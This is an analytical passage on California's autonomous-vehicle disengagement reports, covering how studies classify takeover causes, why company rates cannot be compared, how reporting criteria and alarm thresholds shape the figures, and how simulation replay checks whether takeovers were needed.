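Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to find causes and effects in new disengagement reports, using examples labeled by three student workers. One entry attributes a driver's disengagement to a "planning discrepancy" in how the vehicle determined its speed. The students marked "planning discrepancy" as the cause and assigned it to the planning category. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on finding causes and effects, but the best score was 0.75 when a model also had to assign the category.

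Those scores measure how well the model reproduced the students' labels. The students worked from the company's sentence and had no sensor data to check it against. If an engineer wrote "planning discrepancy" when the car had failed to detect a cyclist, the students would all choose the wrong category and the model would reproduce it.

The earlier study *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) used a cruder method. It searched the descriptions of 5,328 disengagements from the first years of reporting for keywords, and assigned each disengagement to the category with the most matches. It identified problems in the machine-learning parts of the system, including perception and decision-making, as the primary cause. Zhang and colleagues caution that this method can leave many entries without a known cause. It also depends on words such as "perception"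 meaning the same thing at every company.

Repetitive descriptions are another problem. Ward combined the 2023 reports into a set of 6,584 disengagements and found only 312 different descriptions. Khan and colleagues found that distinct descriptions made up 4% of the 2022 and 2023 reports. Each company tends to fill in its own template, so the same sentence can describe hundreds of events.

Ward used software to sort the 312 descriptions into eight clusters and named each cluster after reading its most common words. More than half of the disengagements fell into a single cluster, so he divided it again by hand. He identified 1,926 disengagements, 29% of the year's total, in which a wrong prediction had led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Despite its size, that count may come from only a handful of stock sentences. If one company had worded its template differently, Ward could have found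 a different leading cause of disengagements in California.

The same repetition undermines the usual significance tests, because entries copied from a template are not independent evidence about causes. Zhang and colleagues found a highly significant association between a disengagement's cause and its initiator, but their test treats all 9,511 entries as independent.

#### Why the perception figures vary

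Perception accounts for 10% to 21% of disengagements in the four samples. Some of that variation may reflect changes in the cars, but much of it could come from differences in how the studies categorize disengagements. Khan and colleagues have a separate category for errors in predicting what other road users will do next, and it is their largest at 24%. Boggs and colleagues had no such category, so they would have put similar errors under planning, perception or something else.

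Kohanpour and colleagues put 39% of their entries in a class called "operator takeover", which repeats the initiator column instead of giving a cause. If all of those entries were driver-initiated, about half of the driver takeovers in the sample had no other explanation. Leaving them out would lower the share of disengagements initiated by drivers from 77% to 63% and raise the share attributed to perception from 10% to 16%.

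Individual descriptions can be just as vague. One template that Ward reprints gives the root cause of a takeover near a lane boundary as an object, lane detection "or other issue". A researcher could reasonably code that as perception, but the company did not say that perception had failed. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories mostly describe what the system did inadequately and that the underlying fault remains unknown.

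Even a correct perception label would describe the driving system, not its monitor. Zhang and colleagues attribute 1,320 disengagements to perception, of which the automation initiated 322 and drivers initiated 998. Counting every entry as a genuine hazard would imply that monitors missed 76% of perception failures.

The result changes substantially under other assumptions. If only a fifth of the driver takeovers were necessary, the miss rate would be 38%. If all the driver takeovers but only half the alarms were necessary, it would be 86%. All three figures leave out failures that neither the monitor nor the driver noticed.

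The split is more extreme for control problems, where drivers initiated 2,291 disengagements and the automation only 71. This may mean that monitors rarely detect poor steering or braking, but it may equally mean that drivers feel a jerky manoeuvre, dislike it and take over before any threshold is reached. Zhang and colleagues list discomfort among the main reasons for driver takeovers.

### Modelling the rate over time

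Hong and colleagues modelled when disengagements happened and did not use the descriptions. They used data from December 2017 onwards because earlier reports gave monthly totals instead of exact dates. Their two-year sample covers four companies.

| Company | Vehicles | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
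| Pony.ai | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

The model assumes that all cars in a fleet share an underlying rate, which can change from day to day. The expected number of disengagements for car *i* on day *t* is:

*λᵢ*(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × *xᵢ*(*t*)

Here *xᵢ*(*t*) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and *λ*₀(*t*) is the fleet's rate per thousand miles, so a car that drives twice as far should have twice as many disengagements. The reports give mileage only by month, so Hong and colleagues spread each month's miles evenly over its days. They then fitted several standard curves from software reliability research to *λ*₀, and a more flexible curve to check whether those were adequate. They found no sign that cars within a fleet had different rates.

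Waymo's fitted disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony.ai's appeared to fall from 10 to 0.1, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so the uncertainty around its curve is wide.

Hong and colleagues combined disengagements that began with a warning and those the driver initiated, so their curves cannot show which kind became rarer. Fitting a separate curve to each kind would help, but the smaller fleets have too few events. Pony.ai's 43 disengagements would leave perhaps twenty for each curve.

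Consumer Watchdog's figures allow a rough comparison with 2025. Waymo had about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, the same as at the end of 2019. Zoox had 0.016, less than a thirtieth of its earlier rate. Both companies' cars, routes and software could have changed in those six years, so a steady rate does not show that the monitor stayed the same.

### Disengagements before a crash

Crash reports offer a partial check, since a collision is harder to dispute than a driver's judgement. In *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) used the early reports and found one crash for every 178 disengagements. They also argued that the wording and structure of California's rules made the data less clear and less useful.

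Later summaries of this ratio differ in meaning. Song and colleagues write that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. Ward describes an average of one crash per 178 disengagements, which does not imply that the crash and the disengagement were part of the same event.

The same ambiguity affects Banerjee and colleagues' results. Song and colleagues report from them that 0.8% of disengagements led to crashes and that 23% of crashes involved a disengagement. But dividing all 42 crashes in the sample by its 5,328 disengagements gives 0.8%. If only 23% of those crashes, or about ten, involved a disengagement, the share of disengagements that led to a crash would be closer to 0.2%.

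To examine the sequences of events directly, Song and colleagues read all 233 crash reports that companies had filed with the DMV before January 2020. They selected the 168 in which the car had been driving itself before the crash or before a disengagement that preceded it. A disengagement occurred in 41 of these, and they looked for each one in the annual disengagement reports to find its cause.

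| Cause of the disengagement | Number |
|---|---|
| Operator's precaution | 19 |
| Another road user's reckless behaviour | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the automated vehicle | 3 |
| Planned test | 2 |
| Operator's error | 1 |

Song and colleagues attributed none of the 41 to a problem with the vehicle's perception, hardware or software. This is weaker evidence for the monitors than it seems, because they had to infer the causes from the companies' descriptions. A car that makes an unwanted movement may well have a software problem, and a driver who takes over as a precaution may have seen a hazard that the software missed. In the 16 cases of reckless behaviour, it was not always clear from the reports whether the driver or the car initiated the disengagement, so some of these cases could be correct alarms that came too late.

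A sample of crashes leaves out most of a monitor's successes, because there is no crash report when a monitor detects a fault early and the driver takes over safely. It also contains many situations with little time to react. In 68% of the disengagements, the next event was the collision. In the other 127 crashes, neither the car nor the driver had ended automated driving beforehand. Some of these may have involved a missed hazard, but often another road user ran into a stopped automated car, which an alarm might not have prevented.

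Some of the 41 disengagements were missing from the annual reports, so Song and colleagues had to take their causes from the crash reports. The companies may have decided that these takeovers did not meet the legal definition of a disengagement, but that is hard to argue when a driver took over for safety and a collision followed. The omissions were noticeable only because the crashes had created a second record. A takeover that prevented a crash usually has no such record, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of those are missing.

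## Why companies' disengagement rates are hard to compare

In California's first disengagement reports, Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per thousand autonomous miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980. Some of that gap must come from engineering, since Google drove 424,331 miles in the period and Mercedes-Benz only 1,337. But the two companies also counted different events as disengagements, drove on different roads, and gave their drivers different instructions.

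How the rates are calculated matters less. Dixit and colleagues, who calculated the two rates, seem to have averaged each company's monthly rates, so a month with very little driving counts as much as a busy one. Dividing total disengagements by total miles, using the counts on Consumer Watchdog's website, gives 0.80 for Google and 723 for Mercedes-Benz. The ratio is about 900 to one with either method.

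The highest and lowest rates were even further apart in 2016, when Bosch reported 1,467 disengagements per thousand miles and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported 0.2. Harris warned that the difference did not mean Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer, because each company counted disengagements in its own way.

### What each company counted

Google said in its first filing that it was trying to gather data, not to minimise disengagements. According to the account on Consumer Watchdog's site, Google encouraged handovers from the car so that engineers could learn from them. The automation initiated 272 of Google's 341 disengagements. Google listed those 272 as technology failures, a category that included anything from a broken wire to an odd sensor reading, and some of those cars could probably have continued safely.

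Google was much stricter about which driver takeovers to include. Harris reports that Google's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but the company reported a takeover only if a later simulation showed that the car would have done something unsafe. In the first reports, 69 takeovers met this standard. In 13 of them the car would have hit something, and the other 56 involved problems such as misread traffic lights.

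This filter has a large effect on the rate. If drivers made just 3,000 unreported takeovers on Waymo's 635,868 California miles in 2016, counting them would have raised its rate from 0.2 to about 5 per thousand miles. The filter also helps explain why the automation initiated 80% of Google's disengagements, while drivers initiated at least 75% in the later multi-company samples.

#### Apple's change of criterion

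Apple changed which disengagements it reported partway through its first reporting period and gave figures for both parts. Until June 2018 it reported every manual takeover and every time the software handed back control. From July it reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* describes the letter that contains the figures.

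| | April 2017 to June 2018 | July to November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 24,604 | 56,135 |
| Manual takeovers | 40,198 | Only if "important" |
| Software disengagements | 36,359 | Only if "important" |
| Total reported | 76,557 | 28 |
| Per 1,000 miles | 3,112 | 0.50 |

Apple's disengagement rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000. Its cars may have improved that summer, and the later miles may have been easier, but the new criterion must account for most of the drop. It probably changed Apple's rate by more than the gap between Google's and Mercedes-Benz's rates.

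News coverage combined the two periods. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) points out that the combined data give one disengagement every 1.1 miles, which doesn't match the rate in either period.

The early figures made Apple look bad, but they are more useful for studying monitors than the later ones. They show that the software handed back control about 1.5 times per mile because of problems with control, motion planning, perception or communication between processes. After the change, the public record no longer included alarms that Apple considered unimportant.

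Apple's disengagement rate rose again in 2019, to 8.4 per thousand miles, according to Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. That was 17 times the rate for "important disengagements", and one can't tell from the figures alone whether the cars, the routes or the criterion had changed.

#### Takeovers that nobody reported

The legal definition left room for disagreement over individual events. In one case, a Cruise car ran a red light in San Francisco after its safety driver took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise left the event out of its report because it believed the driver had not acted out of concern for safety and the technology had not failed (Hawkins, in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*). Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* took the view that the takeover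 did meet the definition.

Cruise later reported no disengagements for 2023, when it drove 583,624 miles with a safety driver. At its 2020 rate, it would have had about 20. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) could not explain the zero, or the zeros reported by AutoX and Mercedes-Benz. Chance alone would almost never produce zero disengagements when about 20 were expected, so either the cars had improved a great deal or Cruise had changed what it counted.

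### Systems and miles outside the reports

The rule covered systems at SAE Level 3 and above, and Tesla is the clearest example of a company whose cars mostly fell outside it. Tesla told the DMV in 2020 that its "Full Self-Driving" software was a Level 2 system, meaning it assists a driver who must supervise at all times. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in California for six straight years. In July 2025, Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers who use this software, and those miles do not count as autonomous test miles either.

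Takeovers from a Level 2 system can be just as informative about missed hazards. In a November 2020 letter, Tesla said that a test version of its software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things (Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021)). Apple's test drivers also had to take over for emergency vehicles and construction zones. Before July 2018, Apple reported those takeovers to the DMV, but a Tesla owner's takeovers for the same hazards did not appear in the reports.

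Tesla's reports are no better as a guide, because they cover so few miles. It reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles in 2016, almost all of them in four cars over one long weekend. In 2019 it reported none in a single demonstration run of 12.2 miles. By the factor of 3 used earlier, a run that short with no disengagements is compatible with a true rate of almost 250 per thousand miles, yet it would put Tesla at the top of any ranking for that year.

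#### Commercial and out-of-state miles

The reports covered only driving under testing permits, so they omitted the commercial driving that a company trusts most. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 37.9 million miles in Los Angeles without a human driver. According to Reuters, it logged just over 13 million test miles in all of California between 2014 and 2023. Some of the Los Angeles miles may have counted as driverless testing, but the rest fell outside the reports.

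This also makes the remaining test miles less representative. As software matures, a company can move it into commercial service and use its testing program for new vehicles, new cities and unfinished code. Its reported disengagement rate could then worsen even as the commercial service improves.

California's disengagement reports also leave out testing in other states. Waymo drove six million miles across the country in 2018 (Waymo, 2019), of which about 1.26 million, or 21%, appeared in its California report. Uber ended a pilot in San Francisco rather than apply for a permit, then moved to Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require disengagement reports.

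The missing miles could distort a company's rate in either direction. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has consulted for the DMV, told Hawkins that a company wanting to look good could drive easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020) quotes the radio reporter Jack Stewart on the opposite scenario, in which a company might test buggy new software near its California headquarters while its commercial service runs smoothly in Arizona.

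### Where the cars drive

Bigelow (2019) reports in *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* that Cruise did almost all of its 2018 testing on the streets of San Francisco and told the DMV that it sought out the hardest situations there. Waymo's filing for 2016 describes testing mostly on suburban streets in and around Mountain View (Waymo). Ford kept its two test cars on Interstate 10, between Los Angeles and the Arizona border, and had three disengagements in 590 miles, according to an article on Consumer Watchdog's site.

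Differences in routes can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A has 0.8 disengagements per thousand miles in cities and 0.08 on freeways, while company B has 1.0 and 0.1. A is better on both kinds of road. But if A drives 90% of its miles in cities and B only 10%, A's overall rate is 0.73 and B's is 0.19, so A looks almost four times worse.

Separate rates for each type of road would correct this, but outsiders cannot calculate them from the California files. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not how many miles they drove on each type. An analyst might see, for example, that 40 disengagements happened on streets and 10 on freeways, but not know how far the cars drove on either.

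In 2018, Cruise reported 0.19 disengagements per thousand miles and Waymo 0.09. Cruise's rate was about twice Waymo's, and the difference in routes could easily account for that. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, wrote in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about an hour in the suburbs. Vogt stood to benefit from that comparison, and nobody outside the two companies had the data to check it.

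### When drivers step in

Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities. A takeover under that policy is weak evidence about the monitor's performance, because the monitor may not have had time to raise an alarm. If another company's drivers wait to see whether the car can handle the situation, they will take over less often on the same street with the same software, and a larger share of their takeovers will involve a real problem.

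In a January 2020 post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. The stated causes often don't show which disengagements were of this kind. Toyota's research institute described almost all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", which according to Fenwick meant any kind of disengagement.

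Companies also differ in how they respond to alarms. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains that the software usually handles problems itself, but test teams often disengage anyway to be safe. One company reports such an alarm as a disengagement, while another records it only in an internal log.

### Pressure to lower the rate

Journalists used the annual filings to rank companies. For 2020, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first with 29,945 miles per disengagement, Cruise second with 28,520 and the Chinese developer AutoX third with 20,367.

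Those rankings depend on very few events. Waymo had 21 disengagements and Cruise had 27, and two more for Waymo would have put Cruise ahead. AutoX had two in 40,734 miles and would have ranked first with one. A company therefore has an incentive to dispute how a single takeover is classified.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, wrote on his blog Safe Autonomy (2020) that a company gets a worse disengagement rate if it tells its drivers to take over early, and that its next round of funding may depend on that rate. He gives the invented example of a car about to run a red light late at night. The driver sees an empty junction and lets the car continue because the company wants few disengagements. If a monitor failed to detect the light, the disengagement data will not include the missed hazard, because the driver did not take over.

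Companies can also filter takeovers after they happen. Koopman imagines a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have crashed. That company would leave out a takeover where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. Google counted more takeovers than this rule would, including those where the car would have broken a traffic law. But according to an article on Consumer Watchdog's site, Smith still wanted to know how bad the outcome had to be before Waymo counted a takeover.

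Permits also put pressure on companies. A company needs documented test miles to progress towards a driverless service in California, and it might reasonably expect the DMV to question a high disengagement rate. There is little published evidence that companies acted on these incentives. Vogt accused companies of choosing easy demonstration routes to limit disengagements, and Fenwick reports that some in the industry accused competitors of making their test miles easier over time. Both accusations come from people with an interest in criticising rivals, and Koopman explicitly did not claim that anyone was doing it on purpose.

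#### Loosening the monitor

As the fleet A example showed, a company can also lower its rate by making the monitor less sensitive. How many more hazards the monitor then misses depends on where the company sets the alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 suspicious moments in 100,000 miles, 100 of which are real hazards, and raises an alarm whenever a score passes the threshold. Scores for hazards and for harmless moments each follow a bell curve, and hazards score two standard deviations higher on average. The driver catches 80% of the hazards the monitor misses and makes no unnecessary takeovers.

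The three columns show the results with the threshold at 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the average harmless score.

| | Sensitive | Medium | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 143 | 60 | 20 |
| Hazards that the monitor catches | 84 | 69 | 50 |
| Hazards that only the driver catches | 13 | 25 | 40 |
| Hazards that nobody catches | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Reported disengagements | 240 | 154 | 110 |
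| Driver-initiated share | 5% | 16% | 36% |
| Monitor's miss rate | 16% | 31% | 50% |

The disengagement rate falls by more than half, from 2.4 to 1.1 per thousand miles, because the company removes far more false alarms than correct ones, but the monitor's miss rate triples. If the drivers also hesitate and catch only half of the missed hazards, the insensitive monitor's total drops further, to 95 disengagements, and the number of hazards that nobody catches rises from 10 to 25.

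Fewer false alarms can be a benefit, as the Fremont crash showed, so the insensitive setting is not necessarily more dangerous. But a company's headline disengagement rate improves with every alarm it removes, including the ones that were needed. The rising share of driver-initiated disengagements is a warning sign that outsiders can see, although the share would rise less if drivers hesitated to take over.

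### The dispute over the metric

In early 2020, three developers criticized the disengagement metric. Waymo said that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, Cruise called it a myth that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use, and Aurora called the metric "misguided". Aurora's 2019 rate was high, at 10.6 disengagements per thousand miles, according to Hawkins, but Waymo and Cruise had two of the lowest, at 0.076 and 0.082, so a bad result doesn't explain their criticism.

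Cruise was less critical a year later. Crowe reports that it published a blog post about its 28,520 miles per "reportable disengagement" and said it had had no such disengagements in the last three months of 2020. Waymo kept its position, saying its testing covered too many vehicles, software platforms and objectives for one annual rate to predict real-world performance.

Smith called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives they create, and wanted companies to publish detailed summaries of their testing instead. Koopman recommended that California stop requiring disengagement reports and encourage measures of how safely companies test on public roads. The California DMV told Hawkins in 2020 that nobody should use the reports to compare companies. In February 2026, two months before it abolished the reports, the DMV repeated that it had not designed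 them for such comparisons.

Consumer Watchdog still compared companies by their disengagement rates. *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven* contrasted Waymo and Cruise with Uber, which had reported 70,165 disengagements in 26,899 miles, and with Apple, whose figure combined its two criteria. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber's drivers had to prevent a serious accident about once every 200 miles, a rate about 500 times lower than Uber's 2.6 disengagements per mile. The years and cities differ, but much of the gap probably comes from counting all takeovers in one case and only the serious ones in the other.

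The group has a stronger argument for keeping the reports public. Adam Scow, one of its advocates, told Bigelow that people in other states knew almost nothing about the testing on their roads. Public filings also let outsiders challenge what companies report. In 2018, eight companies had to give the DMV further details about their disengagements after filing reports that Consumer Watchdog considered evasive. The reports can be useful in these ways without comparable rates, because outsiders can question a vague description even if the total means little.

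#### Nuro in 2025

Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi, reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its rate more than tripled, from 0.49 to 1.55 per thousand miles. Consumer Watchdog used these figures to argue that Uber should not deploy the technology, and also compared Nuro with Waymo and Zoox.

The comparison with Waymo and Zoox has all the problems described above. The group also misread an average when it wrote in its headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements happen at random, an average of 646 miles apart, about a third of 700-mile stretches will have none.

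Nuro's own increase from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss. Chance cannot explain it, since the 95% ranges are roughly 0.39 to 0.59 disengagements per thousand miles for 2024 and 1.35 to 1.75 for 2025. The 2024 rate was not unusually low, since the 2019 rate was also 0.49.

The timing makes it less likely that the cause was the switch to a new vehicle, the Lucid Gravity. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported on 29 October that people were still driving the Lucid cars manually. Manual miles do not count, and the reporting year ended a month later. Nuro might instead have tried new software or harder routes in its older cars, changed its instructions to drivers, or reported events it previously left out. It might also have made its monitors more sensitive, in which case a higher rate could mean fewer misses.

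Despite the increase, California later gave Nuro a permit to test the Lucid cars without a human operator in two counties, at up to 45 miles per hour, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*.

### Comparisons that survive

Disengagement rates mostly cannot be compared meaningfully between companies. Apple's case suggests that the criterion alone can change a rate several thousandfold, and few gaps between companies are larger than that. A ranking would be informative only if the companies used the same criterion, drove similar routes and gave their drivers similar instructions, and readers cannot check any of these from the California files.

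Comparing one company's rate across years is more useful, provided its criterion stays the same. Cruise reported 105 disengagements in 129,764 miles in 2017 and 86 in 447,621 miles in 2018, a fourfold improvement in the rate. Its criterion may have left out takeovers like the one at the crosswalk, but the trend still holds if it left them out in both years. A move to easier roads is unlikely to explain the improvement, since almost all of the 2018 miles were in San Francisco, and there were enough disengagements to rule out chance.

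Even then, the trend describes the whole test operation, including the car, its monitor and its driver. Splitting the trend by who or what initiated each disengagement reflects the monitor's performance more closely. The table compares Google's first report with Waymo's 2023 figures from The Robot Report.

| | September 2014 to November 2015 | December 2022 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a safety driver | 424,331 | 3,669,962 |
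| Initiated by the automation | 272 | 21 |
| Per 1,000 miles | 0.641 | 0.006 |
| Initiated by the driver | 69 | 191 |
| Per 1,000 miles | 0.163 | 0.052 |

Disengagements initiated by the automation became about 110 times rarer per mile, while those initiated by drivers became only about three times rarer, so drivers' share of disengagements rose from 20% to 90%.

A less sensitive monitor would produce this pattern, but so would better hardware and software, since a car with fewer faults gives its monitor less to detect. The monitor may also still raise alarms that the car now handles itself, for instance by slowing down or pulling over, where the 2015 car would have handed control to the driver. In discussing Waymo's 2016 report, Smith asked whether the car could have pulled over instead of disengaging. Waymo's logs of alarms and threshold changes could distinguish between these explanations,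 but California never required companies to publish them.

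## Checking logged takeovers afterwards: simulation replay and failure predictors

A takeover log records that a person stepped in, but not what the car would have done otherwise. Companies that keep the sensor recordings can replay the takeover in a simulator with nobody stepping in, to see whether it was needed. They can also collect thousands of takeovers as examples of failure and test whether software could have predicted them from the seconds of recording before each one. This helps show whether a better monitor could have raised an alarm in time.

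### How engineers replay a takeover

A detailed public description comes from Waymo's own staff. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, replay each takeover in up to five steps:

1. They rebuild the moment before the takeover, giving the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. They let the driving software continue as if it were still in control, which produces a new path for the car.
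3. They compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the simulated car never overlaps another road user, the replay ends without contact.
4. If there is an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how that person would have reacted to the simulated car.
5. They check for contact again, and estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

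The fourth step removes simulated crashes that would be unlikely in reality. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so that vehicle's recorded path runs straight through the simulated car. If the car had really kept slowing, the driver behind would probably have braked too, so the model estimates when they would have reacted and how hard they could have braked or swerved.

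Schwall and colleagues ran each replay with the software version the car was using at the time. Newer software could have made the results look too good, because Waymo's developers had already learned from the same takeovers.

### Google's 13 simulated contacts

Google used an earlier form of replay for its first California filing, which covered 424,331 miles on public roads, as Fortune (2016) reported. The filing listed 272 alarms and 69 driver takeovers. According to an article on Consumer Watchdog's site, Google classified 13 takeovers as "simulated contacts". In these cases, the simulated car made contact that Google believed a human driver could reasonably have avoided.

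All 13 simulated contacts belong to the 69 driver takeovers. They are probably misses by the monitor, because the drivers acted without an alarm. Another press article on Consumer Watchdog's site wrongly puts them among the 272 alarms, which would make them correct detections.

The 13 contacts also put a lower limit of 4.6% on the monitor's miss rate. The rate is that low if all 272 alarms were needed, since the monitor then missed 13 of 285 known hazards, and it rises to 100% if none were needed. The table shows the miss rates in between, and the rates if all 69 driver takeovers count as hazards. Counting all 69 is reasonable because a misread traffic light, for example, can be dangerous even when nobody is hit.

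| Share of the 272 alarms that were needed | False alarms per 1,000 miles | Miss rate, counting 13 hazards | Miss rate, counting 69 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 8.7% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 32% | 72% |
| 0% | 0.64 | 100% | 100% |

Just 13 unnoticed hazards would almost double the lowest figure for the miss rate, from 4.6% to 8.7%. A count of 13 also has a 95% range of about 6 to 20 by chance, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7% even if every alarm was needed and nobody overlooked anything.

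Fortune's article also noted that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents, none of them Google's fault. The simulated contacts suggest that the test drivers deserve some of the credit for that record.

#### Why the alarms are harder to replay

Replaying the 272 alarms would narrow the range considerably, but Waymo's second filing (2016) describes replay only as a way to evaluate driver takeovers. Replay would work just as well for some alarms. When a rounding error made Pony.ai's monitor report a location mismatch, the sensors and driving software were working properly, so engineers could have switched off the check in a simulator and let the car continue.

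Hardware faults are harder to replay in simulation. Waymo's alarms included lost communication between the main and backup driving systems, unusual accelerometer or GPS readings, and irregularities in steering or braking. If the steering is failing, engineers have to simulate the fault as well as the traffic, and the recording may be wrong if a sensor is failing.

A replay also covers only a few seconds. A car that has lost its backup system can probably drive safely for the next ten seconds, so the replay would end without contact and the alarm would look false. The backup matters only if the main system fails later, which might happen on the same trip or never. To decide whether such an alarm was needed, engineers have to set an acceptable level of risk for the rest of the journey, which cannot be determined from a replay.

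The second filing shows how much the lower limit on the miss rate depends on the number of alarms. Between the two reporting periods, Waymo's alarm rate fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while the rate of driver takeovers fell by only 19%. There were roughly 45 alarms and 80 driver takeovers in 2016. The main text of the filing doesn't give the number of simulated contacts, but if the same share of driver takeovers led to contact as before, there would have been about 15. The lower limit would then be 15 out of 60 (15 contacts plus 45 alarms), or 25%. The rise from 4.6% could mean that the monitor had become worse, but the limit would also have risen if Waymo had only repaired faulty hardware or removed false alarms.

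### Waymo's 29 simulated contacts in Arizona

Schwall and colleagues applied replay to many more miles. Their study covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven without an operator from January 2019 to September 2020. It counts every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

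There were 20 actual contacts, and another 27 takeovers led to contact in the replay. Two of the actual contacts happened after an operator had taken over, and the replay showed that they would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues therefore count these two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

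| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The two columns differ because operators can prevent some kinds of collision more easily than others. An operator who sees a truck rolling through a stop sign can brake, but can usually do little when another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind at a traffic light. Takeovers therefore overrepresent hazards that are visible from the driver's seat and leave time to act, and a study of replayed takeovers has the same bias.

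#### How few takeovers would have ended in contact

In the replays, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. Since 29 did, there must have been more than 29,000 in total, or at least 4.8 per thousand miles. For the same year, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per thousand miles in California. The two rates come from different cities and use different definitions, since Schwall and colleagues count every time the automation switched off, for any reason.

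This changes the share of takeovers that look necessary. Of the 69 driver takeovers in Google's first filing, 19% would have led to contact. In Arizona, the figure was below 0.1%. The difference is weak evidence about the operators or the cars, because Google had discarded thousands of routine takeovers before it calculated anything. Applying the 19% to the Arizona records would overestimate the number of necessary takeovers by a factor of almost 200.

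Comparing the rates per mile avoids this problem. Google had one simulated contact per 33,000 miles and Waymo one per 210,000. This sixfold difference isn't a reliable measure of improvement, because the routes were different. Google also described its 13 contacts as ones a human driver could have avoided, whereas the Arizona count includes some that probably nobody could have avoided.

#### Contact and miss are different things

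In several of the 29 simulated contacts, the driving system had recognised the hazard, so the 29 cannot all be counted as misses by the monitor. In one replay, another vehicle came towards the Waymo car in the wrong lane late at night. The software braked fully and stopped the car before the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. In another, the software predicted that a tractor-trailer would run a stop sign and slowed the car from 44 to 31 miles per hour before the impact. An alarm might still have prompted the operator to swerve.

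Six of the simulated contacts look more like misses. In four, the Waymo car turned right across a vehicle that was trying to pass it on the right. In the other two, it moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane. The software carried out a manoeuvre that the operator had judged unsafe, although the other drivers had often driven badly and one was going more than 30 miles per hour over the limit. Schwall and colleagues describe how the car moved in these cases, but not what its monitors registered.

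Koopman warned about the opposite error, in which a takeover that prevented a near-miss counts as contact-free. Waymo's engineers look for near-misses when they analyse takeovers, but the published totals don't include them.

### What the simulator assumes

The outcome of a replay can depend on a fraction of a second in the reaction time modelled for another driver. Suppose the simulated car brakes from 30 miles per hour to a stop, and another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. The following car covers 13.4 metres in each second before its driver brakes, so if both cars brake equally hard, they touch only if that driver takes longer than about 1.1 seconds to react. Changing the modelled reaction time from 1.0 to 1.25 seconds therefore changes the result from no contact to a collision.

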